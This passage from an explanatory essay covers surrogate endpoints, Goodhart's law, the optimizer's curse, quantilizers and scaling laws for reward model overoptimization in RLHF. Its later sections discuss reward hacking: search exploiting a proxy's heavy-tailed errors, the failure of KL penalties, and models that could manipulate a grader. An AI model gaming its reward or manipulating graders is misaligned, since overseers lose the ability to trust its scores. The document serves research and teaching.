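- Might the treatment harm patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might a common cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

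The answers are matters of judgment. For a formal guarantee, *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. In the treated group and in the untreated group, a higher surrogate goes with an equal or better chance of a good outcome.
2. For every surrogate level, the share of people above it is at least as large with treatment as without.
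3. At every surrogate level, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

These suffice because we can turn the untreated group into the treated group in two steps, neither of which makes its outcomes worse. First, we give the untreated group the treated group's surrogate readings but keep the untreated chance of a good outcome at each reading. More people now have high readings, which go with good outcomes, so the group does no worse. Then we replace the untreated chances with the treated ones, which are at least as good at every reading. The group again does no worse, and it now matches the treated group.

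In the invented trial, treated patients with few beats do worse than untreated patients with few beats, which breaks the third condition. The marker example breaks the second, because every untreated patient is above 2 but only 80 of the 100 treated patients are. A short trial that records only the surrogate can test the second condition but not the third, which concerns the true outcomes of people who take the new treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed data, but checking them still requires observed outcomes.

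Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so even a completed trial can't show whether the people whose surrogate improved are the people whose outcome improved. Liu and colleagues consider a range of patterns that would fit the data and choose the use of the surrogate with the best worst-case performance across them. If the surrogate could still be misleading given the data, their method shrinks its weight toward zero. In simulations, this caution reduces predictive accuracy somewhat. The method can also transfer a result to a population with a different mix of patients, provided that similar patients respond to the treatment in the same way, but it doesn't offer a way to transfer it to a different drug.

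### Validation across many trials

To test a surrogate across different drugs, statisticians compare many trials. Each trial gives one point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome. If the points lie close to a line, the next treatment's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on the true outcome.

This is a harder test than correlation among patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, reports that candidate surrogates usually pass at the level of patients but more rarely at the level of trials. For instance, patients whose tumors disappear may live longer even when treatments that make more tumors disappear don't extend survival. The paper attributes such gaps to direct effects of the treatment, common causes, and doctors who change a patient's treatment in response to the surrogate. The review *Surrogate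 Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a similar standard for regulators. Trials must show that the marker fully captures the treatment's effect on the clinical outcome, even if the marker is biologically plausible and correlates with that outcome.

Medicine may have a few dozen relevant trials for a surrogate, while large online platforms each run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experiments last no more than a few weeks, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. The workshop participants largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two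 months 95 percent of the time.

The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, such as pricing and content quality. Facebook engineers removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

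Comparing results across many experiments can make a proxy look more reliable than it is. If chance puts users who are already more active into one arm of an experiment, that arm will score higher on both the short-term and the long-term measure. Across many experiments, the estimated effects on the two measures will then be correlated even if no treatment had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then estimate the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other.

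### The surrogate index

Economists often have several early outcomes and no obvious way to weigh them. Athey and colleagues combine them into a *surrogate index*, the long-term outcome that one would expect from a person's early outcomes and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

They estimate this function from older data in which the long-term outcome is known. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. The result equals the average long-term effect under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random for people with the same background. Together, the early outcomes must satisfy Prentice's criterion. And people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same long-term prospects in both datasets, an assumption called *comparability*. Earlier work on surrogates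 relied on comparability without stating it.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed participants in four places for 36 quarters, or nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its long-term results. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the program there. In Riverside, the program actually raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

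| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the program's effect on quarterly earnings at $239, close to the true effect of $249. The average effect over those six quarters was $327, which was too high because the program's benefits faded over time. The index was closer because it used data from the other places on how much early employment carries over into later years.

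The employment estimates stay between 5.5 and 6.5 points for every period longer than six quarters in the published results, so the success doesn't depend on a lucky cutoff, even though six quarters was chosen with the answer already known. The index also worked across somewhat different programs, since Riverside's program pushed people to take any job while the other places put more weight on training.

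With the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Prentice's criterion held at six quarters, as treatment had almost no remaining link with long-term employment (t = 0.5, where values beyond about 2 in either direction count as evidence of a link). Comparability failed, because long-term employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere with the same early outcomes (t = −3.0). A uniform gap lowers the treated and control groups equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which may be why the estimate was still good, but a gap that varied with the early outcomes might not cancel.

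The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points; without comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4. An analyst with only six quarters of data from Riverside, the situation the method is meant for, couldn't have run either test. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

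*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to a search because it uses an index to choose a policy for targeting customers. The index's estimates of the average effect matched estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies that instead maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between index-based policies and policies based on the true outcome had little statistical power, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

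### When a search proposes the next treatment

A track record covers only the treatments people have tried. Participants in the platform workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same class, so an index learned from notification changes could badly mislead a team that changes how posts are ranked. At least one participant thought broader measures can carry over between classes. The two views are compatible if a surrogate's reliability depends on whether the new change works through the same mechanism as the old ones.

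One participant described how a team can break the mechanism linking a surrogate to the outcome by pursuing the surrogate. Suppose that past changes which raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending every user a notification every seven days, but the figure then rises for a reason that played no part in the earlier experiments. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well when all the advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product.

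This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways an intervention can separate a metric from its goal, and a fever illustrates two of them. Infection raises body temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A doctor who wants to cure the infection but judges success by the reading could dip the thermometer in cold water, which they call *metric manipulation*. The doctor could also give a drug that lowers the temperature without treating the infection, which is an *intermediary intervention* because it acts on a link between the goal and the metric.

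In the remaining case, a *shared cause intervention*, the intervention acts on something that affects both the metric and the goal. For example, scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains every student in test-taking, both scores may rise, but one score will then be a weaker predictor of the other. The intervention can do some good here, although doing more of it may not.

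Causal failure happens only when someone intervenes on the proxy. An insurer who picks customers with few early heartbeats will get people who live longer on average, because the correlation is real, but a doctor who suppresses early beats with encainide will not make patients live longer. Suppose the best absorbers among the laboratory's 1,000 materials tend to contain zinc because the most skilled chemists happened to work with it. A model that scores zinc materials higher will help to sort the existing catalogue, but a program that uses the model to design new materials will add zinc to poor ones without improving them.

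Search makes this worse because it selects the changes that raise the surrogate most, however they do so. One notification trick can outscore many genuine improvements, just as one overrated candidate in 1,000 can become the champion. If a team launches the trick and then looks for more changes like it, the surrogate's past success rate no longer applies to the changes the team is testing.

Past experiments are also least informative about the large effects that a search is meant to find. Platforms usually stop a test early when its effect is very large in either direction, so long-running experiments tend to have modest effects. A change with a huge short-term gain may therefore lie far outside the data supporting the surrogate, where extremal failure is also a danger.

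Using several surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the website to clicks, since clickbait that raises clicks may not hold anyone's attention, and they expect multiple tests to reduce "teaching to the test" in the same way. But each added measure blocks only the shortcuts it detects, and a search that maximizes the combined index can look for changes that raise all its parts.

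The more direct remedy is to measure the true outcome for some of the treatments that the surrogate favors. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are valuable for evaluating a surrogate and that nothing can replace them. CAST, one such experiment, tested drugs in patients for whom they had already succeeded on the surrogate, and counted deaths.

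## What does searching do to a proxy's errors?

A surrogate can mislead a search even if nobody manipulates it and its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

### Why the champion disappoints

Call a surrogate unbiased if each material's score equals its true value on average, over the errors the surrogate might have made. As before, x* is the best material and x̂ the champion. Then

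f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x*) − f(x*).

The first step holds because x* is worth at least as much as the champion, and the second because the champion has the highest score. The last expression is the error on one fixed material. The true values alone determine which material that is, so its error averages zero. The champion's over-prediction therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if an error can ever raise another material's score above the best one's. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

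With three equally good options and normal errors, the proxy overestimates the highest-scoring option by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value. If three options are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, it averages 0.21, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92 percent of the time. The averages for unequal options come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper printed 0.22 and 0.05, which made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does as the options move apart.

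Errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose two equally good materials each score 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 percent of the time, so the error of the top-scoring material averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points. If the two errors are always the same, it averages zero.

### The price of a longer list

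Ma and Zhao bound the over-prediction for a list of any length N. If the errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the champion's expected over-prediction is at most σ√(2 ln(N + 1)). For N ≥ 2, this is at most 2σ√(ln N).

To see where the logarithm comes from, take M such errors and any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of all M exponentials, and each of those averages at most e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

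expected largest error ≤ (ln M)/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing t = √(2 ln M)/σ makes the right side σ√(2 ln M). M is N + 1 because a zero joins the N errors, so that only over-prediction counts. The errors can depend on one another in any way.

Over-prediction does grow this fast when all N materials are equally good and their errors are independent and normal. The champion is then the material with the largest error.

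| Materials on the list | Expected largest error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 4.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 5.3σ |

If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-scoring material out of a million equally good ones will score about 24 points too high. That is only about twice the over-prediction for a list of 100, even though the list is 10,000 times longer.

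The regret in this case is zero, though, because the materials are all equally good. The optimizer's curse by itself makes the laboratory expect too much, which matters if it promised a customer the predicted value, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice.

Searching for the highest score leads to bad choices when some scores are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a −$20 action about 90 percent of the time.

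### Rare errors at the top of the ranking

Some surrogates are accurate on nearly every candidate and badly wrong on a few. Suppose a model over-predicts a fraction p of materials by more than some amount τ, and the laboratory draws N materials at random and takes the champion. The champion can be an over-predicted material only if the pool contains one. Each draw avoids such materials with probability 1 − p, and all N draws avoid them with probability (1 − p)^N. So the champion is an over-predicted material with probability at most

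1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1 percent and N = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. For the same model it is 9.5 percent in pools of 100 and more than 99.99 percent in pools of 10,000.

Some surrogates reach this ceiling. For example, a model might correctly score ordinary materials at 50 but give 100 to one material in a thousand that actually absorbs nothing. Whenever a pool contains both kinds, the search selects a material that absorbs nothing, and the regret is 50 points. A chemist who tested 100 materials at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no errors.

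Other surrogates stay far below the ceiling. Ma and Zhao trained two by the same method, and each over-predicted about a quarter of the candidates. One never selected an over-predicted champion, and the other always did. Scoring a material at 30 when it is worth 10 does no harm as long as the champions score 90. The damage depends on whether the over-predicted candidates also score highest, which an audit that tests champions can reveal but the fraction p can't.

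### Light and heavy tails

Material 417 scored 92 and absorbed 71. Suppose true absorption in the catalogue averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the model adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the scores then comes from true absorption and half from error, so on average half of any material's lead over the mean is real. A score of 92 is 42 points above the mean, which gives an expected absorption of 50 + 21 = 71. This is the mildest form of regressional Goodhart, because each extra point of score still raises expected absorption by half a point.

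This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas study a more general model in which the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the search keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. How the average true value changes as the threshold rises depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

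A score of 10 could come from a merit of 5 and an error of 5, or from no merit and an error of 10. If merit and error are both standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion (e²⁵) times more likely, because the probability density falls so steeply that two moderate values are more likely than one extreme value. With heavier tails, where the density falls like e^(−√x), the error of 10 with no merit is almost four times more likely than the even split. Extreme scores then tend to come from one source alone, and if extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, that source is usually error.

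Suppose one material in 100 is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, and the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Choosing a material at random gives an average value of 0.1.

| Score must exceed | Share of materials that pass | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| (no threshold) | all | 0.10 |
| 11 | 1 in 55 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 390 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 |
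| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

A moderate search multiplies the value by 55, but a stronger search loses nearly all the gain. If the errors were instead normal with a standard deviation of 3, the average would be 9.7 at a threshold of 11 and almost exactly 10 at a threshold of 20.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both patterns in general. Write V for the true value and X for the independent error. As the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates if

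- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does;
- V has a much lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ·Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The proof depends on how the threshold t reweights the candidates. A candidate of value v passes if its error X exceeds t − v, so its weight is Pr(X > t − v). When v is moderate and t is very large, a heavy tail makes this weight almost equal to Pr(X > t). Good and bad candidates then pass at nearly the same rate, so the average value of those that pass is about what it was before selection. The remaining cases contribute almost nothing. Very low values matter little because V has a finite mean. Value and error are rarely both large, because with heavy tails the sum usually exceeds t through one large term. That term is rarely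 the value, because values near t are much rarer than errors near t.

The average true value of the candidates that pass instead rises without limit as the threshold t rises, if the true value V has no upper bound and a finite mean, and the error X has a tail light enough that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero. For any level c, a candidate worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass, while one worth more than c + 1 passes with any error above t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so nearly every candidate that passes is worth at least c. Because this holds for every c, the average grows without limit.

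"Catastrophic" here means only that the search does no better than random choice. If error and value are independent, selecting for a high score can't make the average value worse than that, because for any given error the threshold removes only the candidates with the lowest value.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of real graders' score distributions. The graders were AI models trained to predict human ratings of text, and they scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. This evidence is limited because the models were small even for 2024, and because light-tailed scores are only suggestive evidence of light-tailed errors.

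### When the error depends on the candidate

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this model, as Kwa and Thomas acknowledge. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects and also to be harder to evaluate, so extreme values and extreme errors would occur together. Dependence can also help, as when a mathematical proof is both excellent and easy to check.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. They track the correlation between goal and measure as optimization increases, and prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. When goal and error can depend on each other, the cases can be classified by the average true value that passing candidates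 approach as the threshold rises. In the *benign* case this average reaches its maximum, even though the score eventually stops distinguishing among the remaining candidates. This happened with the normal errors above, where nearly every material that passed was worth 10. In the weak case the average stays below the maximum, as in the table, and in the strong case it falls to the minimum.

A strong case can arise even without heavy tails or biased scores. Return to the catalogue in which one material in 100 is worth 10 and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3. Now suppose one material in 1,000 is corrosive and worth −10, and the model scores these materials less accurately, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 20. Every score is still right on average. Among materials that score above 11, the average value is about 9. Above 20 it is −8.8, and above 30 it is almost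 exactly −10. The corrosive materials are rare and usually get low scores, but they are the only ones with errors large enough to produce a score of 30.

*Extremal* Goodhart is a different kind of dependence, because it can occur without any noise. Suppose a material's absorption depends only on its pore width, s, and equals 20s − s². Absorption rises to 100 at s = 10 and falls back to zero at s = 20, where the structure collapses. The laboratory has tested only materials with s between 0 and 5. The best straight-line fit to those results, 15s + 4.2, has an R² above 0.99. A search that uses this line to choose among materials with s below 10 picks the best one available, but a search that can go up to 20 picks a material that absorbs nothing, for which the line predicts 304.

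More testing within the old range wouldn't have prevented this. Regressional errors appear in any random sample, so the laboratory can measure and allow for them, but extremal errors occur in the region the search is moving into, where there are no data. A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post makes this objection to treating errors as noise. Smiles are a good sign of happiness among people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with more artificial faces than human ones. Similarly, an expert's judgment of a proposal is unlikely to be reliable if the proposal manipulates the expert.

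*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow and developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. The results for corrosive materials support the second claim, since you couldn't predict the results at a threshold of 20 from those at 11. The first claim is harder to assess because it concerns the limit of very strong optimization and assumes that a discrepancy nobody has characterized is unlikely to be favorable.

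### What the proxy leaves out

We know the direction of the dependence in one common situation. When people value several things and the proxy includes only some of them, the errors come from the things it omits, and a search can increase those errors by using up resources that the omitted things need.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with L attributes that people value and that compete for resources. An agent maximizes a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. They prove that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the optimization settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final. They also show that true utility in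 the final state falls below any given level if the minimum is low enough.

In Neth's example, a planner who measured only happiness drove beauty to zero in this way. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example in which the same search first raises true value and then lowers it. True value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and resources limit x + y to 20. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 10, where the value is 22. Some resources are unused at first, so the agent can raise x to 10 without reducing y, which brings the value to 30. After that, each added unit of x requires giving up a unit of y, and the agent continues until x = 20 and y = 0, where the value is 20. If all the resources had been in use at the start, the value would have fallen from the beginning.

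The proxy rises steadily, so the agent can't use it to detect the turning point. The commenter points out that knowing that exactly one attribute is missing, or that value and resources are both simple sums, wouldn't help much. The agent should never stop if the missing attribute is worth less than x or if resources are unlimited.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. Before looking at the scores, the decision-maker writes down a prior probability distribution for the true values and a description of how accurate the scores are. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to combine these with the scores, and chooses the option with the highest expected true value. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* popularized the idea.

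In the normal catalogue, the remedy shrinks material 417's score from 92 to 71 before anyone tests it. If the prior and the accuracies are right, corrected estimates have no optimizer's curse, because each one is the average true value given all the scores, and choosing by those scores adds no information.

If all the scores are equally reliable and the errors are normal, shrinking the scores doesn't change their order, and the laboratory still chooses number 417. The choice can change when reliability varies. Suppose another material scores 80 but belongs to a well-studied family for which the error has a standard deviation of 5. On average, four fifths of its 30-point lead over the mean is real, so its corrected estimate is 50 + 24 = 74, which is higher than number 417's. Correction can also stop a search from going too far. In the heavy-tailed example, a material that scores just over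 11 has an expected value of about 9.3, while one that scores 100 has an expected value of about 0.14, so someone who knew the error distribution would choose the material with the lower score.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) offers a correction that doesn't require a prior. It constructs estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given that the option won, for example when a researcher reports the best of several policies in a randomized trial. The correction changes how well the researcher expects the winner to perform, but not which option is chosen.

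Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy relies on the prior and the estimated accuracies, and a wide enough search will find the flaws in those too. Suppose a catalogue's true absorptions average 50, and both absorption and measurement error have a standard deviation of 5. The laboratory halves each material's measured lead over the mean, which is the right correction for most of them. But for one material in 100, unknown to the laboratory, the error has a standard deviation of 10. In a list of 100, the one odd material seldom scores highest, so this rarely matters. In a list of a million, the best ordinary material scores about 84 and has an expected absorption of about 67, while the best of the 10,000 odd ones scores about 93. The laboratory corrects the 93 to 72 and chooses that material, but its expected absorption is only 59.

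According to Arbital, the same problem affects an AI system that is uncertain about what people value and avoids options it is unsure of. Its uncertainty protects people only where it matches the actual error in its estimate of their values. A search over many options will favor those where the system is confident but wrong. More learning may not help, because the system can become certain about the target its designers wrote down even if that target is wrong.

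Armstrong replies that we usually know something about how proxies fail and can build that knowledge in. He considers an agent that knows only that its proxy may be wrong. If its uncertainty is symmetric, so that any error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in expectation and the agent maximizes the proxy as if it were perfect. But people who worry about Goodhart's law believe more than this. They believe that maximizing the proxy would be worse than some default policy. Write π₀ for the default, π̂ for the policy that maximizes the proxy, and d = f − f̂ for the missing part of the true value. The belief that f(π₀) > f(π̂) then implies

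d(π₀) − d(π̂) > f̂(π̂) − f̂(π₀) ≥ 0.

So the uncertainty is asymmetric, and an agent that accounts for this will maximize something other than the raw proxy. The restriction also becomes stronger as the agent becomes more capable, because it can push the proxy further above its default level.

Armstrong grants that this single fact isn't enough to lead the agent to a good goal. A commenter gives one reason. Suppose the default policy has a proxy score of 0, the highest-scoring policy has 10, and a quite different policy has 9.9. Knowing that the policy scoring 10 is worse than the default rules out that policy, but it doesn't count against the one scoring 9.9 unless the agent also knows the two go wrong in similar ways.

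## How much search can an imperfect proxy bear?

A laboratory that can't correct its model can still search less. In the heavy-tailed catalogue described earlier, a moderate search greatly raised the average true value, but a stronger one lost nearly all of that gain. To stop at the right point, the laboratory needs to measure how hard it is searching and have some idea of how hard it can search before the gain starts to shrink.

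### What a KL budget allows

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q be a base distribution, such as a random draw from the catalogue or the answers a language model gives before anyone trains it against a grader. A search replaces Q with a new distribution P, and

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the search changes nothing, and it grows as P concentrates on outcomes that were rare under Q.

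Drawing n candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the base distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or less if candidates can tie. The divergence is 3.6 nats for best-of-100, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. Moving all the probability onto an event with a base probability of one in a million requires ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, so a search limited to 3.6 nats cannot make such an event certain.

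A search with that budget can still make the event common. Because KL is an average, a distribution can put about 30 percent of its probability on the one-in-a-million event, keep the relative probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged, and stay within 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 selects one of 100 draws, so it can raise the probability of any event at most 100-fold, here to one in 10,000. Two searches with the same KL can therefore carry very different risks.

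### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a search that limits how much the probability of any action can rise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal with the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *q-quantilizer*, works in three steps:

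1. Choose a base distribution over actions, such as what a competent person might do.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Draw at random, in proportion to the base probabilities, from the top fraction q.

Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative and that the proxy ignores. The quantilizer gives each action either no probability or at most 1/q times its base probability, so

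expected cost = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (Q(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × base expected cost.

This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. The quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score of any method with this guarantee. A method can keep the guarantee for every possible cost only if it never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q, and it scores highest by applying that full factor to the top-ranked actions first and working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to one.

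*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect of q with a text generator that has three possible outputs. Their probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third output is the worst but has the highest score.

| Fraction q | Probability of the worst output | Average true quality |
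|---|---|---|
| 100% (no search) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate search helps because the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly. Below about 6 percent, the quantilizer does worse than no search.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people doing the task cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a 1 percent quantilizer may cause one once in 100. The post *when to use quantilization* adds the assumption that the proxy accounts for the mistakes demonstrators often make, even if its designer forgot some other possible failures. KL penalties similarly depend on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that these penalties can produce good policies when the reference policy already performs well, and they designed their reward-repair method for cases where no such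 policy exists.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. An agent that quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 10 percent can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by 10¹⁰. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires the agent to draw and rank them. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a plan that people would almost never try. Making a one-in-a-billion plan likely requires q near one in a billion, which leaves the cost bound too loose to be of much use.

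### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as search increases. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then searched against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

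The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

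With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats of KL, or about best-of-1,400. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per answer. Best-of-n is fairly safe because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

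Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. A KL limit that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

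Adding a KL penalty to the reward didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL. It only made training settle sooner, much as early stopping would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute most of the decline in gold score to extremal Goodhart, in which search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not. Because the gold model defined the truth, the experiment couldn't detect cases where human raters prefer an answer that only looks good.

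These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work found similar patterns. Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

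*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data as a variable. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K passes a level set by ln M, further search brings no gain. More data raises that level slowly. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million doubles ln M and raises the best achievable performance by about 41 percent.

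### Why a KL penalty can fail

All these curves come from particular reward models. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that limiting KL doesn't protect the true value when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors, that policy's true value may be no higher than the base policy's.

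The proof works by assigning a small probability to enormous errors. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Each row below describes a search that raises the average error by more than 10. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1. It uses the average of the ratio P/Q, whereas KL uses the average of the ratio's logarithm.

| Errors above | Probability before search | Probability after search | KL (nats) | χ² |
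|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

Larger errors need less probability to produce the same average. They are also rarer to begin with, but KL grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, so the total KL falls toward zero as the errors get larger. In the last row, 99.9 percent of the policy's behavior is unchanged, yet the average score has risen by more than 10 with no improvement in what people care about. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising their average by 10 would require a KL of at least 67 nats.

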